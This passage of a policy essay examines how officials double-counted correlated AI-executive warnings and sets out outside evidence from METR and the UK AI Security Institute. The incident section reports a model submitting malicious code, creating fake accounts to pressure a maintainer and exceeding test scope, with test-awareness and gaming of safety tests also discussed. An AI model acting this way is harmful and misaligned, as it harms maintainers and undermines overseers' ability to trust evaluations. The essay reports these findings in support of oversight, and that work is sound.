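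There is therefore little sign that the four lab leaders' agreement changed anything in Congress. House leaders did not announce a broader effort to regulate AI, and many Democrats had already said they would take up the subject in 2027 if they won a majority. The agreement made it harder to argue that regulation would be an attack on the industry, and it may have helped make outside evaluators a normal demand. OpenAI's promise to admit them followed directly from Amodei's essay, and neither company needed a law to do what it had promised.

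### How well the four signs of double-counting fit

Officials rarely cited the number of executives as a reason to believe the warning. Trump did find "a lot of commonality" among the technology leaders when they signed his voluntary accord, but he had called the idea a conspiracy when some of the same people asked for limits. Sacks similarly went from suspecting the companies of regulatory capture to praising them for "accepting responsibility". Both men therefore seem to have listened selectively rather than neglected correlation.

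No official appears to have publicly asked what each company had seen that the others had not. Trump could easily have asked on September 29, when he sat at one table with the technology leaders, though he or his staff may have asked in private. The November statements are too recent to tell whether officials will become more confident because the executives repeated themselves. No official clearly reversed position in response to the executives. Trump went from denouncing the slowdown to signing an accord in 15 days, but he opposed binding rules throughout.

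There is perhaps a 30% chance that at least one senior American official treated the September agreement as stronger evidence than it was, compared with 65% for the warnings of 2023. There is about an 80% chance that at least one gave the agreement too little weight, with Trump the most likely example. Giving it too much weight probably changed no major government measure (there is a 3% chance that it did). Giving it too little is more likely to have mattered, at perhaps 15%, because the president could have asked Congress for binding rules and did not. The chance is not higher because he had favoured light regulation since his first day back in office, and would probably have resisted binding rules even if he had given the four men's agreement the right weight.

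## What would discounting change in policy, and how can it be done?

An official who allows for the overlap between executives' statements stays closer to her earlier view than a colleague who counts each statement as independent evidence. After four warnings she is less worried than the colleague, and after four reassurances she is more worried. Whether she should adopt a measure also depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent.

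She should also check where her earlier belief came from. If she formed it by listening to Altman in 2023, his next warning partly repeats evidence she has already counted. If she took it from the anonymous 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, it rests mostly on the views of people other than the company heads.

### Halving the probability

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, which is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. A government is considering two measures. A duty to report incidents would cost $1 billion and remove 2% of the risk. A long pause in training would cost $1.5 trillion and remove half of it. The expected benefit of each is:

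probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × $10 trillion

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if the probability is 40% | Benefit if it is 20% | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | $1 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| Long pause in training | $1.5 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 30% |

Halving the probability doesn't change the decision on the reporting duty, but it reverses the decision on the pause. The senator in the earlier example, who started at 5% and heard four warnings, faces almost the same choice. Her probability should be 39% if the correlation between the executives' errors is 0.25 and 23% if it is 0.5, so her view of the pause, but not of the reporting duty, depends on how far their evidence overlaps.

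Discounting can also favour regulation. After four reassurances, the reporting duty is still worth $1.8 billion to the senator if she allows for a correlation of 0.5, but only about $0.1 billion if she double-counts them.

A larger loss would lower both thresholds. If the catastrophe cost $100 trillion, the pause would be worthwhile above 3%, and the discount would rarely change the decision. The argument would then be about whether a pause halves the risk and whether another country would continue anyway. The number of executives who give a warning is not evidence on either question.

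Where the overlap does decide the question, better evidence is worth a lot. Suppose the senator is at 30%, where the pause is no better or worse than doing nothing, and an independent test is equally likely to move her to 40% or 20%. At 40% she would order the pause, for an expected gain of $500 billion, and at 20% she would not. The test is therefore worth $250 billion to her before she knows the result. These figures are invented, but they show why a government that doubts the executives should spend more on gathering its own evidence.

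### Whether people can learn to correct for overlap

People can largely correct the error in the laboratory. Enke and Zimmermann ran several versions of their experiment that drew attention to the original estimates behind the intermediaries' reports, with 46 or 47 people in each:

| What participants received | Median χ |
|---|---|
| The standard instructions | 0.68 |
| A different number of computers, combined in a different way ("Many Stimuli") | 0.25 |
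| A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Independent reports in some rounds and overlapping ones in others ("Alternating") | 0.02 |
| Advice to work out the average of the computers' own estimates | 0.00 |

In the Alternating version, each intermediary passed on one computer's estimate unchanged in some rounds and averaged it with computer A's in others. Participants learned before each round which arrangement applied. Nobody told them how to do the calculation, but seeing both arrangements was apparently enough for most of them to notice the effect of the overlap. A briefing for legislators could do the same by showing an example of four separate findings next to the four executives' actual statements.

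Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, found another remedy in three experiments on investment. Participants who read a description of the correlation between assets' returns ignored it when choosing investments, while those who drew sample outcomes themselves took it into account. Staff could adapt this by showing committee members the companies' past forecasts beside the actual outcomes, so that members could see how often the companies had been wrong together.

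Nobody appears to have tried these remedies on officials. A committee's staff would first have to work out how much the executives' evidence overlaps, which the experimenters already knew in their studies.

### Working out who relied on whom

Staff can start by tracing each statement to its first source, listing its date and whatever the speaker cites. This is useful even when the evidence is sound. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, listed its main conclusions, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed what they might imply. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the study and had seen only the public version. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon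 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentioned the study while summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. A reader who saw the finding in all three places would still have evidence from only one study.

The next step is to ask each witness what they have seen first-hand. Before a hearing, a committee could send every company three written questions: What have you observed in your own systems that the other companies have not? Would you have said the same if your rival had not published his essay? What result would have led you to say the opposite? If the answers all arrive on the same day, no witness can follow another's lead, as the May 2025 witnesses could when they answered in turn. Companies could give confidential answers privately to committee staff.

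Staff should also write down what each speaker would gain from being believed, and correct for that as well as for the overlap.

Counting groups of similar witnesses is better than counting individuals. If the errors of ten employees of one company have a correlation of 0.8, the ten provide only as much information as 1.2 independent sources, so treating them as one source loses very little. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who ignores a heavy overlap between a second opinion and what she already knows never does better by combining the two than by relying on one of them, which is another reason to limit the number of similar witnesses. A committee that cannot estimate the overlap between four chief executives might learn more by inviting one of them and giving the other three seats to an outside evaluator, a critic and someone from a company that an AI system has attacked.

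Finding dissent takes deliberate effort, because a statement doesn't list the people who declined to sign it. Staff can ask the organisers whom they approached and who refused, then invite one of those who refused, preferably someone who has seen the evidence and has something to lose by disagreeing.

Reporters can do much of this in a sentence. Readers learn more from "Three executives endorsed Amodei's essay" than from "Four executives warned". A newspaper that reprints an agency's story can name the agency, and a reporter who quotes two people from one company can say so.

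### What outsiders can measure

The remaining step is to look for evidence that does not come through executives. Much more of it existed by late 2026 than in 2023.

METR's best-known measurements use public models, so it needs no company's permission to publish them. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and reports how long a task the models can handle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR's original results showed the length of task that models could handle doubling every four months, and the new ones showed some abilities still growing exponentially. The models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of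 AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results bear on Amodei's first reason for slowing down, that AI was advancing faster because it helped build its successors. They confirm that progress was rapid, and they suggest that people were still doing the parts of research that are hardest to check, which a listener could not have learned by counting endorsements.

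Evaluators need access inside a company to get evidence about its unreleased models and internal research. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive the employee-like access Amodei had promised. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team had six members and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

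Anthropic could still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

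Readers can see that conclusion but cannot check most of what led to it. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its study is therefore a second reading of Anthropic's evidence by people outside the company, which is stronger evidence than another executive's endorsement but weaker than a separate set of observations.

An earlier pilot covered more companies, with less information withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Except where noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. But a mistake in METR's method would affect its findings about all four companies, so governments need several evaluators as well as several companies. Anthropic says it is also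 working with SecureBio and Accenture.

### Checks on reassurance

Outside evaluators can test a company's reassurances as well as its warnings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its wording and small sample.

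METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a later report in November. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra noticed a similar gap. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress, but she read METR's study as showing that it already had.

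METR is not wholly independent of the companies. According to its website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. An organisation that needs access has a reason to soften its criticism, though Anthropic gave METR closer access in October after METR's blunt review in May.

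### Government tests and incident reports

In July 2026, during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and the company's usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

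An official could learn more about dangerous behaviour from this episode than from several executives' opinions about it. AISI saw the behaviour directly, published an incident report within weeks, and then ran further experiments. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe these in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it would say that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

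AISI and Anthropic studied the same incident separately and published on the same day. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations were better training and the models' awareness of being tested, and only the first is reassuring. An official who heard only Anthropic's account might not have known about the disagreement.

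AISI still depends on companies for early access. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company had never bypassed AISI before, and it gave the model only to American organisations. AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, the same week. A government that relies on voluntary testing may have good evidence about one leading model and none about its rival.

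Incident reports are useful because the events they describe happened regardless of what any executive believes. Besides AISI's report, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face hacking. But the public hears only about incidents that someone detects and discloses, so a year with few reports is weak evidence of safety unless companies must report incidents.

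The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and which Bengio chairs, brings together published research and runs no tests of its own. When it cites a METR result, an official still has one result, plus many scientists' judgement of how good it is.

All this evidence is much stronger on what AI systems can do and have done than on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which is the question the executives were answering. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. For now, officials will have to rely partly on judgement, and Cotra proposes that the people making those judgements show their evidence.

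### Discounting as an excuse

Anyone who dislikes a warning can call it correlated and ignore it, even though it may be true. Some of the officials who dismissed the executives in September 2026 came close to doing this. But even if the executives' warnings overlap completely, they still count as one warning, which should raise the senator's estimate from 5% to 14%. To stay at 5%, she needs a reason other than overlap to distrust that warning.

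A committee can guard against selective discounting by setting its rules before it knows what the witnesses will say. For instance, it might decide to count each company once, whether the company asks for regulation or opposes it. Members who want to depart from the rule would have to explain why in public.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the correlation. This is a reason to try several values rather than assume zero, which is the least plausible guess. The reporting duty in the example passes at every correlation from 0 to 1, so the senator can decide on it without estimating the correlation. The pause passes only if the correlation is below about 0.37, so there she needs a rough idea of whether it is above or below that figure. The answers to the committee's written questions would help.

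### When double-counting helps

Perhaps officials should not try to correct correlation neglect. Levy and Razin proved in *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation* (2015) that voters who neglect correlation can make better collective decisions than voters who do not.

In their model, a large electorate chooses between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. One is better for everybody, but voters do not know which, and each leans toward one side. Every voter receives two hints. Sometimes the hints are independent, and sometimes the second is a copy of the first.

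Suppose each hint is right 75% of the time and both favor the left-wing policy. If the hints are independent, the voter should be 90% sure that policy is better. If one is a copy of the other, she should be 75% sure. A voter who leans moderately to the right will change sides at 90% but not at 75%. So when one hint is a copy, she will keep her position if she reasons correctly and switch if she double-counts.

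The mistake is bad for her but good for the electorate. Suppose moderate voters lean left and right in equal numbers. If they all reason correctly about a copied hint, they vote according to their leanings and half choose the better policy, but if they all double-count it, 75% do. Levy and Razin show that with hints of this quality, double-counting raises the better policy's share of the vote, whichever policy it is, as long as between a quarter and three quarters of these moderates lean left.

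Similarly, a senator who firmly dislikes regulation might act on the evidence only if she overrates it. If senators generally cling to their opinions, telling them to discount executives' agreement could make them even less willing to change their minds.

But the result depends on every voter receiving her own hints. In a large electorate most hints are right, so the errors cancel out. Senators who listen to AI executives, however, all hear the same few statements. If Amodei's essay is mistaken, it misleads them all in the same direction, and voting won't correct the error. Levy and Razin contrast their model with one by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein, in which group members share their information before deciding. Such a group behaves like one person who double-counts, and it can do worse than an individual. Committee members could reduce that danger by writing down their own estimates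 before they debate.

The benefit also disappears if voters instead have confirmation bias, which Levy and Razin model as misreading a second hint that contradicts the first. When leanings are spread evenly to left and right, these voters give the better policy the same share of the vote as voters who reason correctly. Several of the officials who quoted whichever executives suited them in 2025 and 2026 seem closer to confirmation bias than to pure correlation neglect.

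In the 2015 model, nobody tries to exploit the voters. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021) adds political campaigners who know that voters neglect correlation. The campaigners could manipulate voters' beliefs by coordinating their messages, even though the voters correctly understood how informative each campaign was by itself. This matters even if AI companies have done nothing of the kind, because if legislators are known to count every executive separately, the companies have a reason to get several executives to speak.
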